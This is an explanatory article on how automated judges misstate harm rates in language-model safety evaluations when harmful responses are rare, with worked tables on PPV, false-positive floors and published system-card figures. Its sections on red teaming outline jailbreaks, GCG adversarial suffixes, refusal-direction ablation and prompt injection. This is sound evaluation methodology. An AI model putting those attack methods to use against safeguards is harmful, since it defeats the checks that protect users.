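# Base rates and judge error when harmful AI responses are rare

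## How automated judges measure the rate of harmful responses

A safety evaluation of a large language model measures how often the model gives harmful answers. Evaluators send the model a fixed list of prompts, many of them requests for help with something dangerous or illegal, and collect the responses. People rarely read every response, because the lists can run to thousands of prompts and laboratories repeat them for each new version of a model. Instead, a program called the judge labels each response harmful or not harmful. A "harmful" label is called a flag. The measured harm rate is the number of flags divided by the number of responses, and evaluators report it in research papers or in the documentation of new models.

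Automated judges make mistakes, and how far these distort the measured harm rate depends on the base rate, the share of responses that are actually harmful. For the best-defended models, the base rate has fallen to around one in a hundred or lower on many standard tests, and at that level even a small error rate can greatly distort the measured rate.

### One evaluation, step by step

AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry association MLCommons, is a well-documented example. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard that defines 12 categories of hazard, including violent crimes, privacy and specialised advice on matters such as health and law, and gives guidance on which responses count as violations. The prompts can be as blunt as "How do I make a bomb?", and the model under test answers each one once, with no follow-up. A group of language models, fine-tuned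 (trained further) for this task, labels every answer violating or nonviolating. People rate a small percentage of the answers to check the group's accuracy. The benchmark then converts the labels into one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent.

Red teaming uses the same method. Testers try to get a model to produce harmful output, often with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around the model's safeguards. Each flag counts as a successful attack, and the share of attacks that succeed is the attack success rate. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 66 reported this rate. Some evaluators calculate it per response. Others calculate it per prompt and count a prompt as a success if any of several attempts works, which can give a much higher figure for the same responses.

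### What does the judging

The simplest judge is a list of refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". If a response contains none of them, the attack counts as a success. Fourteen of the 76 papers used this method. It detects only whether the model declined, so it makes predictable errors. In an example from Wan and colleagues, a model under attack was asked to write fake news. It wrote a joke headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and noted that the headline was false. Because the response contained no refusal phrase, it is counted as a successful attack.

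Trained safety classifiers are more common, found in 39 papers. These are models trained on labelled examples to sort text into safe and unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard appeared most often in the review. Classifiers differ in what they test for. Llama Guard 3 tests whether the text itself is unsafe, while the classifier that comes with HarmBench, a red-teaming benchmark, tests whether the response is an unambiguous instance of the behaviour that the prompt requested. OpenAI's moderation classifier has no category for misinformation, so it is poorly suited to counting fake news.

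Researchers can also prompt a general-purpose language model, such as GPT-4o, to judge whether a response is harmful. Thirty-five papers used this method. The prompts range from a single line requesting a harm rating from 1 to 5 to a rubric with many rules. When the model gives a rating, researchers must choose the score at which a response starts to count as harmful, so the measured harm rate depends on that cutoff as well as on the responses.

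These counts overlap because many papers used more than one kind of judge. They cover work at academic venues up to mid-2025, and the laboratories' internal practice may differ.

Only 13 of the papers used human annotators, but evaluators still use human labels as the standard for checking a judge. The human label on a response is its reference label.

### Sensitivity, false positives and the base rate

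To find out how good a judge is, evaluators take responses that people have already labelled, run the judge over them and compare the two sets of verdicts. Throughout, "positive" means harmful, so a false positive is a safe response that the judge has flagged. Suppose that people have labelled 1,000 responses and found 200 of them harmful, and that the judge's verdicts on the same responses come out like this (the numbers are illustrative):

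| | Harmful by reference label | Safe by reference label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 180 | 8 | 188 |
| Judge does not flag | 20 | 792 | 812 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Five quantities follow from the table.

- Sensitivity (*s*), or recall, is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags: 180 / 200 = 90%.
- The false positive rate (*f*) is the share of safe responses that the judge flags: 8 / 800 = 1%.
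- Specificity is the share of safe responses that the judge leaves unflagged: 792 / 800 = 99%. It always equals 1 − *f*.
- The base rate (*θ*), or true harm rate, is the share of all responses that are harmful by the reference labels: 200 / 1,000 = 20%.
- The measured harm rate (*m*) is the share of all responses that the judge flags: 188 / 1,000 = 18.8%.

Sensitivity and the false positive rate are each calculated from a single column of the table, while the base rate depends on the relative sizes of the columns. Adding another thousand harmful responses would change the base rate a lot but, if they resembled the existing ones, would leave the judge's sensitivity and false positive rate about the same. The measured harm rate depends on all three. Here it is slightly below the true rate because the judge misses 20 harmful responses and wrongly flags only 8 safe ones.

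The 1,000 labelled responses are a validation set, which evaluators use to measure the judge. The test set is the list of prompts they use to measure the model. The two are easy to confuse because both produce responses with verdicts attached. The 20% in the table reflects how somebody put the validation set together, so it gives no information about any model that the judge will later help to test. The test responses usually have no reference labels, since a full set of labels would make the judge unnecessary. The evaluator therefore sees only the right-hand column of the table, which gives the numbers of flagged and unflagged responses, and can't see how the flags divide between harmful and safe responses. AILuminate has people rate a small share of the answers, which gives some information about this split because the rated answers form a small validation set drawn from the test responses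 themselves.

### True by a stated reference

Human labels cannot fully establish a "true harm rate" because people disagree about what counts as harmful. This disagreement comes less from carelessness than from different definitions of harm. Wan and colleagues distinguish between whether the model did what the prompt requested and whether its output could cause harm in the world. Bomb-making steps that would not work are harmful by the first criterion and perhaps harmless by the second. Their labelling guideline uses both criteria, depending on the severity of the request. A response that gives steps for weapons or hacking counts as harmful even if the steps would fail, while fake news has to be plausible enough to do damage.

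Other people could reasonably have written the guideline differently. Of the 76 red-teaming papers in the review, five developed their own definition of harmfulness and 23 gave none, while most of the others took a definition from earlier work or let the judge decide what counted as harmful. Annotators still have to use their own judgment when they apply a written guideline. An annotator with programming experience can tell whether a code snippet would work, but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country because it sounds right. Wan and colleagues, whose labels came from a single annotator, call them "one explicit reference" and decline to treat them as ground truth.

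The true harm rate here is the rate we would get if people applied the stated reference labels to every response. The measured rate likewise depends on the judge. When Wan and colleagues ran eight judges on identical outputs, they got noticeably different attack success rates. Some of that spread comes from judges making errors and some from judges using a different definition of harm, but a two-by-two table of judge verdicts against reference labels counts both as error.

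### How rare harm has become

The large laboratories publish a system card describing the tests and safeguards for each major model. The cards usually give the share of responses that were safe, so the measured harm rate is the remainder. In 2025 Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.1 on single requests that clearly broke its usage policy and reported a harmless response rate of 98.76%, give or take 0.29 points. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, from April, covers the same kind of test, and *Section 8*, an online summary of the card's appendix, lists the result next to that of the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, reports on prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions to override the ones the model should follow. The attack is direct when a user types the instructions and indirect when they are in third-party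 content such as a web page. OpenAI has separately published how often the same model refuses requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests. The second-to-last column is calculated by subtracting from 100%.

| Model | Test | Published safe share | Remainder | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Requests that break policy | 98.76% | 1.24% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Requests that break policy | about 99.2% | about 0.8% | *Section 8* |
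| Claude Mythos Preview | Requests that break policy | 97.84% | 2.16% | *Section 8* |
| GPT-6 Astra | Indirect prompt injection | 99.79% | 0.21% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Direct prompt injection | 99.99% | 0.01% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Cybersecurity jailbreaks | 91.5% (refusals) | 8.5% | OpenAI |

Most of these remainders are near or below 2%, but GPT-6 Astra appears at both 0.01% and 8.5%. So a harm rate depends on the prompts as well as the model, and harder prompts will raise it. The 8.5% is also a looser figure than the others, since a response can be harmless without being a refusal. On the same jailbreak tests, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59% of requests.

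Laboratories make their tests harder because the old ones stop being informative. In its 2025 card for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI wrote that its recent models performed "close to perfectly" on the standard test for disallowed content, and that it would replace the test with a more challenging set. The newer set draws on difficult conversations from real use, chosen around cases that existing models were not yet handling well. OpenAI warns in the GPT-6 Astra card that error rates on this set do not represent average traffic, so harm in ordinary use is presumably much rarer than the hard tests suggest. OpenAI also dropped two prompt-injection tests from that card because recent models had saturated them.

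These measured rates include the judge's mistakes, but they still limit how common harm can be. If a judge catches a share *s* of the harmful responses, its flags include all of those, so the measured rate *m* is at least *s* × *θ* and the true rate *θ* is at most *m* / *s*. For Claude Mythos Preview, the measured rate is 2.16%. Even if the judge caught only half of the harmful responses, the true rate would be at most 4.32%. Harm could be common at that measured rate only if the judge missed nearly all of it.

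If the judge is reasonably sensitive, a low measured rate puts an upper limit on the true rate. The true rate could still be far below the published figure if some of the flags are wrong. In its December 2025 system card for GPT-5.2, for example, OpenAI attributed some of the errors it had counted against the model to problems with the automated grader.

Suppose a laboratory runs 10,000 prompts through a new model, the judge flags 100 of the responses, and the system card reports a harm rate of 1%. On its validation set, the judge wrongly flagged 1% of safe responses, which most people would consider a good result. At that error rate, the judge would flag about 100 responses even if all 10,000 were safe, so the reported 1% could be entirely due to judge error.

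## Positive predictive value: how many flagged responses are harmful

A judge's positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of its flagged responses that are harmful. Machine-learning papers usually call it precision. In the illustrative validation set above, the judge flagged 188 responses and 180 of them were harmful, so its PPV was 180 / 188, or 96%.

Suppose a laboratory now runs the same judge on 10,000 responses from a well-defended model, and 100 of them (1%) are harmful. The judge still catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones, so it flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 99 of the 9,900 safe ones. Only 90 of the 189 flags are correct, and the PPV falls from 96% to 48%. If only ten of the 10,000 responses were harmful, the judge would flag nine of them and about 100 safe ones, and its PPV would be about 8%.

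The judge's error rates are the same in all three cases, but the number of safe responses it could wrongly flag changes. The validation set had four safe responses for every harmful one, while the last case has 999.

### The formula

The same steps work for any judge. Out of *N* responses, *θN* are harmful and (1 − *θ*)*N* are safe. The judge flags *sθN* of the harmful ones and *f*(1 − *θ*)*N* of the safe ones. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags cancels *N* and leaves

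PPV = *sθ* / (*sθ* + *f*(1 − *θ*))

Bayes' theorem gives the same result. The theorem turns the probability of one thing given another into the probability the other way round. Here it converts the probability of a flag given a harmful response, which is the sensitivity, into the probability of a harmful response given a flag, which is the PPV:

P(harmful | flag) = P(flag | harmful) × P(harmful) / P(flag)

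The first term on the right is *s* and the second is *θ*. The denominator is the overall probability of a flag, which is the measured harm rate *m*. Flags come from both harmful and safe responses, so *m* = *sθ* + *f*(1 − *θ*). Substituting this gives the formula above.

Most people find the counts easier to follow than the theorem. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* describes a general consensus that people reason better about such problems when they can see the nested groups (here, the harmful responses among the flagged ones).

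A third version of the formula, written as odds, is the quickest to work out in your head. The ratio of correct flags to false ones is (*s* / *f*) × (*θ* / (1 − *θ*)). In the example, *s* / *f* is 90, so the judge is 90 times as likely to flag a harmful response as a safe one. With one harmful response for every 99 safe ones, there are 90 correct flags for every 99 false ones.

Half of the flags are false when the two kinds of flag are equally common, that is, when *sθ* = *f*(1 − *θ*). Solving for the base rate gives

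*θ* = *f* / (*s* + *f*)

Half of the example judge's flags are wrong when the base rate is 0.01 / 0.91, or about 1.1%. For a judge that catches nearly all harmful responses, *s* is close to 1, so about half of the flags are wrong when the base rate is about equal to the false positive rate *f*. The example judge would need a base rate of about 9% for nine in ten of its flags to be correct.

Improving the judge's sensitivity does little to raise its PPV when harm is rare. At a base rate of 1%, raising the example judge's sensitivity from 90% to 100% lifts its PPV from 48% to 50%. Halving its false positive rate instead, from 1% to 0.5%, lifts the PPV to 65%. The false positive rate matters more because it applies to safe responses, which are nearly all of the responses.

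### Why "98% specific" does not mean that 98% of flags are right

Specificity and PPV are easy to confuse because both describe how well a judge avoids false positives. Specificity is the share of safe responses that the judge doesn't flag, while PPV is the share of flagged responses that are harmful. In the two-by-two table, specificity comes from the "safe" column and PPV from the "judge flags" row. The example judge's specificity stayed at 99% while its PPV fell from 96% to 8%.

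A judge with 98% specificity clears 98% of harmless responses, which does not mean that 98% of its flags are right. Likewise, a judge that catches 90% of harmful responses may not be right about 90% of the responses it flags. Both misreadings can be roughly true on a validation set with many harmful responses, so testing the judge there may not reveal the mistake.

Financial data provide an unusually clean demonstration. In Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, a program looked for sudden price moves in stock-index futures and recorded each one as a major economic announcement. The researchers also had the official list of announcements, so they could check every detection. They ran the program on three sets of candidate times:

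| Candidate times | Share with a real announcement | Detections | False detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Federal Reserve meeting calendar | 100% | 126 | 0 (0%) |
| First Friday of each month | 82% | 122 | 11 (9.0%) |
| Business days 6 to 16 of each month | 10.5% | 596 | 487 (81.7%) |

The program often flagged times when nothing had happened, and the researchers calculated its false positive rate at about 36%. Its PPV on the Federal Reserve's calendar was still 100%, because every candidate there was real. The average PPV from the first two sets would have suggested about 96% on the third, but the actual figure was 18%. The formula predicted that figure almost exactly from the third set's own base rate and sensitivity. Huang and colleagues don't claim to have discovered the formula. They complain that people who build datasets this way almost never measure its effect, usually because they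 can't tell which of their detections are false.

A PPV measured on a validation set therefore doesn't apply to a test set with a different base rate. Evaluators may still be able to use the judge's sensitivity and false positive rate from the validation set, if those are the same on both sets.

### An old mistake in psychology, medicine and computer security

Clinical psychologists faced this problem in the 1950s, when they used test scores and patterns of answers, which they called signs, to sort patients into diagnostic groups. Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, argued that it was difficult or impossible to tell how well most of these tests worked, partly because base rates "are virtually never reported". They had also noticed colleagues mistaking a sign's sensitivity for its predictive accuracy, according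 to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, a later study of the same mistake. That study also describes experiments in which people took base rates into account only when the experimenter supplied them, and then even irrelevant base rates affected their answers.

*Base-Rate Error in the Interpretation of Immunohistochemistry* recounts a question that David Eddy put to about 100 physicians. He asked how likely a woman is to have breast cancer if her risk was 1% before a mammogram and the mammogram comes back malignant. The test detects 79.2% of cancers and correctly clears 90.4% of women without cancer. The formula gives 7.7%, because false alarms among the 99% of women without cancer far outnumber the cancers that the test finds. Eddy reported that physicians misjudged the answer because they neglected the base rate.

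*Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* found that many surgeons partly neglected base rates when answering similar questions. In one of its worked examples, a suspected wrist fracture has a prior probability of 5%. If a CT scan that detects 85% of fractures and clears 75% of intact wrists comes back positive, the probability of a fracture is only about 15%.

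Stefan Axelsson applied the argument to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), and expanded it in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). An intrusion detection system scans a network's logs for signs of a break-in. Axelsson imagined a small installation with a million log records and two intrusions a day, each intrusion leaving traces in about ten records. If every ten records count as one event, there are 100,000 events a day, and two are hostile.

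If the system catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on only one harmless event in 100,000, 66% of its alarms are real. If it catches 70% of intrusions at the same false alarm rate, 58% are real. If it raises a false alarm on one harmless event in 1,000, the installation gets about 100 false alarms a day and only about 2% of alarms are real. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate limits how useful such a system can be, and that detecting more intrusions makes much less difference.

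Axelsson also considered how people respond to false alarms. No one had run experiments on this in computer security, so he turned to research on operators in settings such as power stations and paper mills. It suggested that most operators would have lost all trust in a system by the time half of its alarms were false. Evaluators who check a judge's flags by hand may well react similarly.

Axelsson uses "false alarm rate" in two senses. He defines it as the share of harmless events that set off an alarm, which is *f*. A page later he writes of "a 50% false alarm rate of a total 100 alarms", which is the share of alarms that are false, or 1 − PPV. Someone who sees "false positive rate: 2%" in a paper about judges needs to check whether that means 2% of harmless responses or 2% of flagged responses.

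### Eight judges on the same 1,040 responses

Wan and colleagues, whose review of red-teaming papers appeared above, also ran an experiment that can be used to calculate PPV for real judges. They gave all 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, the dataset that the papers in their review reused most, to two of Meta's openly available models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They attacked each model in two ways. GCG automatically searches for a string of text that gets the model to comply when added to the end of a request. Refusal-direction ablation alters the model's internals to suppress its tendency to refuse. This produced 2,080 responses.

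The first author labelled the 1,040 responses to GCG by hand. The author based the labelling criterion on a pilot set of 520 other responses and then kept it fixed. The labelling screen showed the request, the response and the criterion, but hid the judges' verdicts. When a model agreed to explain how to make a bomb but gave a recipe for sauce, the author labelled the attack a failure because the response didn't carry out the request.

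The author found 48 of the 1,040 responses harmful, 22 from Llama-2 and 26 from Llama-3. This base rate of 4.6% is low, but higher than most of the rates in the system cards quoted earlier.

The researchers ran eight judges on the same responses and published two counts for each: how many of the 48 harmful responses it missed, and how many of the 992 safe ones it added. These are enough to rebuild each judge's full table. Llama Guard 3 missed 3 and added 20:

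| | Harmful by reference label | Safe by reference label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 flags | 45 | 20 | 65 |
| Llama Guard 3 does not flag | 3 | 972 | 975 |
| Total | 48 | 992 | 1,040 |

The judge correctly left 972 of 992 harmless responses unflagged, a specificity of 98.0%. Of the 65 responses it flagged, 45 were harmful, a PPV of 69%. The other 20 flags were wrong, though someone who took "98% specific" to mean that 98% of flags are right would expect only one or two wrong flags.

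The next table does the same for all eight judges. Its first two columns of figures are the published counts, and the rest are calculated from them. The last column is *f* / (*s* + *f*), the base rate at which half of that judge's flags would be false. The four GPT-4o judges use prompts from earlier papers. Two of the prompts ask for a score and two for a yes-or-no verdict, with or without stated criteria for harm.

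| Judge | Missed | Added | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV | Half of flags false at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal matching | 7 | 27 | 85% | 97.3% | 60% | 3.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 94% | 98.0% | 69% | 2.1% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 56% | 99.4% | 82% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 27% | 95.5% | 22% | 14.3% |
| GPT-4o, score, no criteria | 16 | 16 | 67% | 98.4% | 67% | 2.4% |
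| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 10 | 12 | 79% | 98.8% | 76% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o, score, with criteria | 7 | 24 | 85% | 97.6% | 63% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 9 | 8 | 81% | 99.2% | 83% | 1.0% |

All eight judges have a specificity above 95%, within four percentage points of one another, but their PPVs range from 22% to 83%. Small differences in specificity have a large effect on PPV because there are about 21 safe responses for every harmful one. Each extra percentage point in the false positive rate adds about ten false flags, while a judge can make at most 48 correct ones.

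A judge with a high PPV can still miss many harmful responses. About 82% of the HarmBench classifier's flags are correct, but it misses 21 of the 48 harmful responses. Llama Guard 3 misses only three but has more false flags. The GPT-4o judge that gives a score without criteria flags 48 responses, so its measured harm rate of 4.6% equals the true rate. A third of those flags are wrong, and these 16 false flags offset the 16 harmful responses it misses.

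The most extreme case is ToxiGuardrail, a classifier for toxic language that Wan and colleagues tried as a ninth judge but left out of their comparison. It flagged three of the 1,040 responses, none of them harmful, so its PPV is zero. Its specificity is 989 / 992, or 99.7%, higher than that of any judge in the table. Most successful attacks in this dataset produced harmful instructions in polite language, which the classifier was not designed to detect.

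Agreement between judges doesn't guarantee a correct flag. The eight judges unanimously flagged ten responses and disagreed on 112 others. Those 112 included 39 of the 48 responses that humans labeled harmful, so at most nine of the ten unanimously flagged responses can be harmful, and at least one is safe.

### Where the false flags come from

OpenAI Moderation looks only at the response. Of the 40 Llama-3 responses that it flagged, 34 were safe by the human labels, and refusal matching identified 32 of those as refusals. Most were answers to requests about bombs or other weapons. A refusal to help build a bomb may well mention the bomb, and this appears to have been enough to trigger a flag. These false positives distorted the comparison with Llama-2. The two models were about equally vulnerable by the human labels, but OpenAI Moderation gave Llama-3 more than twice the attack success rate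 of Llama-2.

Refusal matching flags any response that contains none of the 37 phrases on its list. Its 27 false flags are safe responses, such as obvious jokes. It could also miss harmful answers, because the list includes "never" and "is not", which could easily turn up in one.

Other flags count as false positives only under the annotator's definition of harm. When asked for a fake news story, Llama-3 wrote an absurd one about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI Moderation flagged it for violence, while the HarmBench classifier and the GPT-4o judge that gives a yes-or-no verdict based on stated criteria treated it as parody. The annotator's definition excludes obvious jokes, but a stricter one could count them as harmful.

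The PPV depends heavily on decisions like this because there are so few flags. If a second annotator had judged ten of Llama Guard 3's 20 false flags harmful, its PPV would have risen from 69% to 85%. Wan and colleagues used only one annotator, so they couldn't measure how often a second would disagree.

The study is also limited to prompts from one English-language dataset and two models from 2023 and 2024. The researchers ran GCG with less computing power than its inventors did, which may have lowered the number of successful attacks. They also left the hazard categories out of the prompt for Llama Guard 3, so the official version might make different errors. The figures are good evidence that judges with high specificity can have a modest PPV, but weaker evidence about how any of these judges would perform on a current model.

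### What the same judge would do at lower base rates

We can use the formula to estimate what share of the responses Llama Guard 3 flags would be harmful if harm were rarer than in this experiment. The projections below change only the base rate and keep the judge's sensitivity at 93.75% and its false positive rate at 2.02%, the values from the 1,040 responses. A later section discusses whether a judge's error rates stay the same as harm becomes rarer.

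| Base rate | Harmful per 10,000 responses | Correct flags | False flags | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% (as observed) | 462 | 433 | 192 | 69% |
| 1% | 100 | 94 | 200 | 32% |
| 0.5% | 50 | 47 | 201 | 19% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 | 201 | 4% |

The number of false flags hardly changes from row to row, because nearly all of the responses are always safe. The number of correct flags falls in proportion to the base rate. At a base rate of 0.1%, a reviewer would read about 22 flagged responses for each harmful one.

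The false positive rate is uncertain because it comes from only 20 responses. Its 95% confidence interval is about 1.3% to 3.1%. With sensitivity held fixed, this interval gives a projected PPV of 13% to 26% at a base rate of 0.5% and 3% to 7% at 0.1%, so most flags would be wrong even at the top of either range.

With a better judge, PPV would still become low, but only at lower base rates. The GPT-4o judge with a yes-or-no verdict and stated criteria had the highest PPV in the experiment, at 83%. Its projected PPV is 34% at a base rate of 0.5% and 9% at 0.1%. For nine in ten of its flags to be correct at a base rate of 0.5%, it would need a false positive rate of about 0.05%, which means flagging one safe response in 2,200. It flagged one in 124.

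The same projection can be made for a higher rate of harmful responses. The judges counted between 66% and 97% of the refusal-direction ablation responses as successful attacks. Nobody labelled these responses by hand, so the true rate is unknown. If 90% of them were harmful and Llama Guard 3 kept the same error rates, only about one flag in 400 would be false, and an evaluator who checked its flags on those responses would find almost no errors.

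## How false positives set a floor under the measured harm rate

Evaluators usually publish a harm rate without the flags behind it, and false flags add to that rate. The measured harm rate appeared above as the bottom half of the PPV formula, where *θ* is the true harm rate, *s* the judge's sensitivity and *f* its false positive rate:

*m* = *sθ* + *f*(1 − *θ*)

Collecting the terms that contain *θ* gives a more useful version:

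*m* = *f* + (*s* − *f*)*θ*

Statisticians call *s* − *f* Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that flags harmful and safe responses at the same rate.

For a completely harmless model, *θ* is zero, so *m* = *f*. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of safe responses, this model will still score about 2%. Each percentage point of true harm raises the measured rate above this floor by *J* percentage points.

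The table below uses a judge with *f* = 2% and *J* = 0.9, which is roughly how Llama Guard 3 performed on the 1,040 hand-labelled responses.

| True harm rate | Measured harm rate | Measured ÷ true |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00% | – |
| 0.1% | 2.09% | 21 |
| 0.5% | 2.45% | 4.9 |
| 1% | 2.90% | 2.9 |
| 5% | 6.50% | 1.3 |
| 20% | 20.00% | 1.0 |

If a developer cuts the true harm rate from 1% to 0.1%, the measured rate falls only from 2.9% to 2.1%.

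The same calculation works for the eight judges that Wan and colleagues compared. The first column of figures gives each judge's measured rate in the experiment, where the true rate was 4.6%. The other two columns are projections that assume each judge's error rates stay the same.

| Judge | Measured (true rate 4.6%) | Floor (harmless model) | Projected at a true rate of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal matching | 6.5% | 2.7% | 3.1% |
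| Llama Guard 3 | 6.3% | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| HarmBench classifier | 3.2% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 5.6% | 4.5% | 4.6% |
| GPT-4o, score, no criteria | 4.6% | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 4.8% | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| GPT-4o, score, with criteria | 6.3% | 2.4% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.5% | 0.8% | 1.2% |

In the experiment, the judges' measured harm rates were all within two percentage points of the true rate. At a true rate of 0.5%, they would all report a harm rate about two to nine times too high.

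A very low measured rate also limits how high the judge's false positive rate can be. OpenAI reported a rate of 0.01% for GPT-6 Astra on direct prompt injection. Unless people removed false flags by hand before publication, whatever scored the responses can't have wrongly flagged much more than 0.01% of the safe ones. So a 2% floor doesn't apply to every published test. Claude Mythos Preview's 2.16% on policy-breaking requests is harder to interpret, because false positives could account for almost none of it or almost all of it.

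### The size of the error when harm is rare

Dividing the error by the true rate gives the relative error:

(*m* − *θ*) / *θ* = *f* / *θ* − (1 − *s* + *f*)

When harm is rare, the first term dominates. Missed harm can lower the measured rate by at most the true rate, so its contribution never goes beyond −100%. The contribution of false positives has no such limit, since *f* / *θ* keeps growing as *θ* shrinks.

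*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of user views that go to content breaking its policies, using a language model to label a daily sample of posts. In one of the paper's examples, 0.1% of views go to violating content and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable content. If the model catches 90% of violations, about half of its flags are false and the measured rate is 90% too high. If it catches only half of them, the measured rate is still about 50% too high.

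Pinterest therefore tunes its labelling prompts to minimise the false positive rate while keeping recall above a minimum. It also treats a sudden rise in the measured rate as suspect, because labelling errors tend to push a rare rate upwards. Staff rerun the labeller on the same posts and send the most influential flags to policy experts before accepting that the rise is real.

A small change in *f* can easily look like a trend. In the 0.1% case, if the labeller's false positive rate rose from 0.10% to 0.11%, the measured rate would rise by about 5% with no change in the content. The smallest weekly changes Pinterest's system can detect are about that size, from 5% to 6.5% for three policy areas. Pinterest keeps its rates confidential, so this comparison only illustrates the scale.

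Pinterest's false positives may be less misleading than those in chatbot tests. Dobi and colleagues report that the content Pinterest wrongly flags is rarely harmless and mostly falls just short of breaking a policy, so an inflated rate still follows what users experience. In Wan and colleagues' experiment, many of the responses that OpenAI Moderation wrongly flagged were refusals to help build weapons, so a rate inflated by them could rise as the model gets safer.

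OpenAI has estimated even rarer events. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates of how often users show signs of a crisis:

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning, thoughts or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 0.15% | 0.03% |

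OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement could change these numbers significantly. It also acknowledged that its detection system has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases, and compared this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. OpenAI did not publish the system's error rates or say whether it had corrected the estimates for them. If 0.01% is simply the share of messages that the system flagged, its false positive rate on messages must be about 0.01% or less, and a rate of 0.005% would account for about half the figure.

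### More prompts do not fix it

Evaluators often deal with an uncertain rate by running more prompts, which are cheap when a program does the judging. This reduces the random variation from one set of responses to another but does nothing about the floor. If the true rate is 0.1% and the judge has *f* = 2% and *J* = 0.9, a typical 95% confidence interval looks like this:

| Prompts | 95% interval for the measured rate |
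|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.2% to 3.0% |
| 10,000 | 1.8% to 2.4% |
| 100,000 | 2.0% to 2.2% |

None of these intervals contains the true harm rate, and the narrowest is the most misleading. It is a good estimate of how often this judge flags this model, but it is wrong as an estimate of the harm rate.

Evaluators can learn more only by studying the judge. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives an interval that includes the uncertainty about the judge's error rates. As the test set grows, the uncertainty from the test prompts shrinks toward zero, and the interval's width then depends only on how many human-labelled examples the evaluators used to measure the judge. Dobi and colleagues report that at Pinterest, the daily ups and downs in many policy areas come less from sampling than from labelling quality and changes in the mix of topics. When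 labelling quality is the limit, they recommend better prompts and targeted human checks rather than more labels.

### When misses outweigh false flags

The measured rate is too low when the judge misses more harmful responses than it wrongly adds, that is, when (1 − *s*)*θ* is larger than *f*(1 − *θ*). The two errors are equal at

*θ* = *f* / (1 − *s* + *f*)

The measured harm rate is too high below this crossover and too low above it. With *f* = 2% and *s* = 92%, the crossover is a true rate of 20%. For the same judge, half of the flags are false at a true rate of about 2.1%. Between 2.1% and 20%, most of the flags are correct, but the measured rate is still too high.

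Lee and colleagues derive the same crossover for judges that mark answers as correct or incorrect. In their example, a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. This judge overstates a model's accuracy when the true accuracy is below 75% and understates it when the true accuracy is above 75%.

Among the eight judges above, the HarmBench classifier has the lowest crossover, at about 1.4%, because it misses many harmful responses and flags few harmless ones. The others range from 4.1% to 24%. Most of the rates in recent system cards are below or close to 1.4%, so if judges like these had produced them, the published figures would mostly be too high.

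That reasoning fails if the judge catches almost nothing. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a chatbot that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. A language model scored each test conversation, and an automatic gate passed or failed it. A positive here is a defect in the service, such as an item the customer never ordered appearing in the cart. In one batch, the gate passed all 100 conversations, so the measured defect rate was 0%. An analyst who read the same conversations in full confirmed 23 distinct defects. In another batch, the gate caught two of nine recurring problems.

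A gate that never fires has *s* = 0 and *f* = 0, so the equation gives *m* = 0 whatever the true rate is. The upper limit used earlier for Claude Mythos Preview, *m* / *s*, is undefined here because *s* is zero. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no correction formula can recover the true rate from such a gate, so someone has to look at the conversations.

The language model noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but the gate failed none of them. The gate responded only to crashes and a few fixed checks, and nobody had connected it to the model's scores. The scoring rubric also had no category for cart or order confirmation mistakes, so the model filed 113 of its 114 notes on them under "brand voice".

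If we count every note as a flag, the measured rate for those 220 conversations becomes 57%, which is probably much too high. Two people labelled 80 conversations from the same project without seeing the model's scores. One found defects in 9 of them (11%) and the other in 15 (19%). The same set of judgments can therefore give a rate far below or far above the truth, depending on which output we count.

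### Errors that cancel

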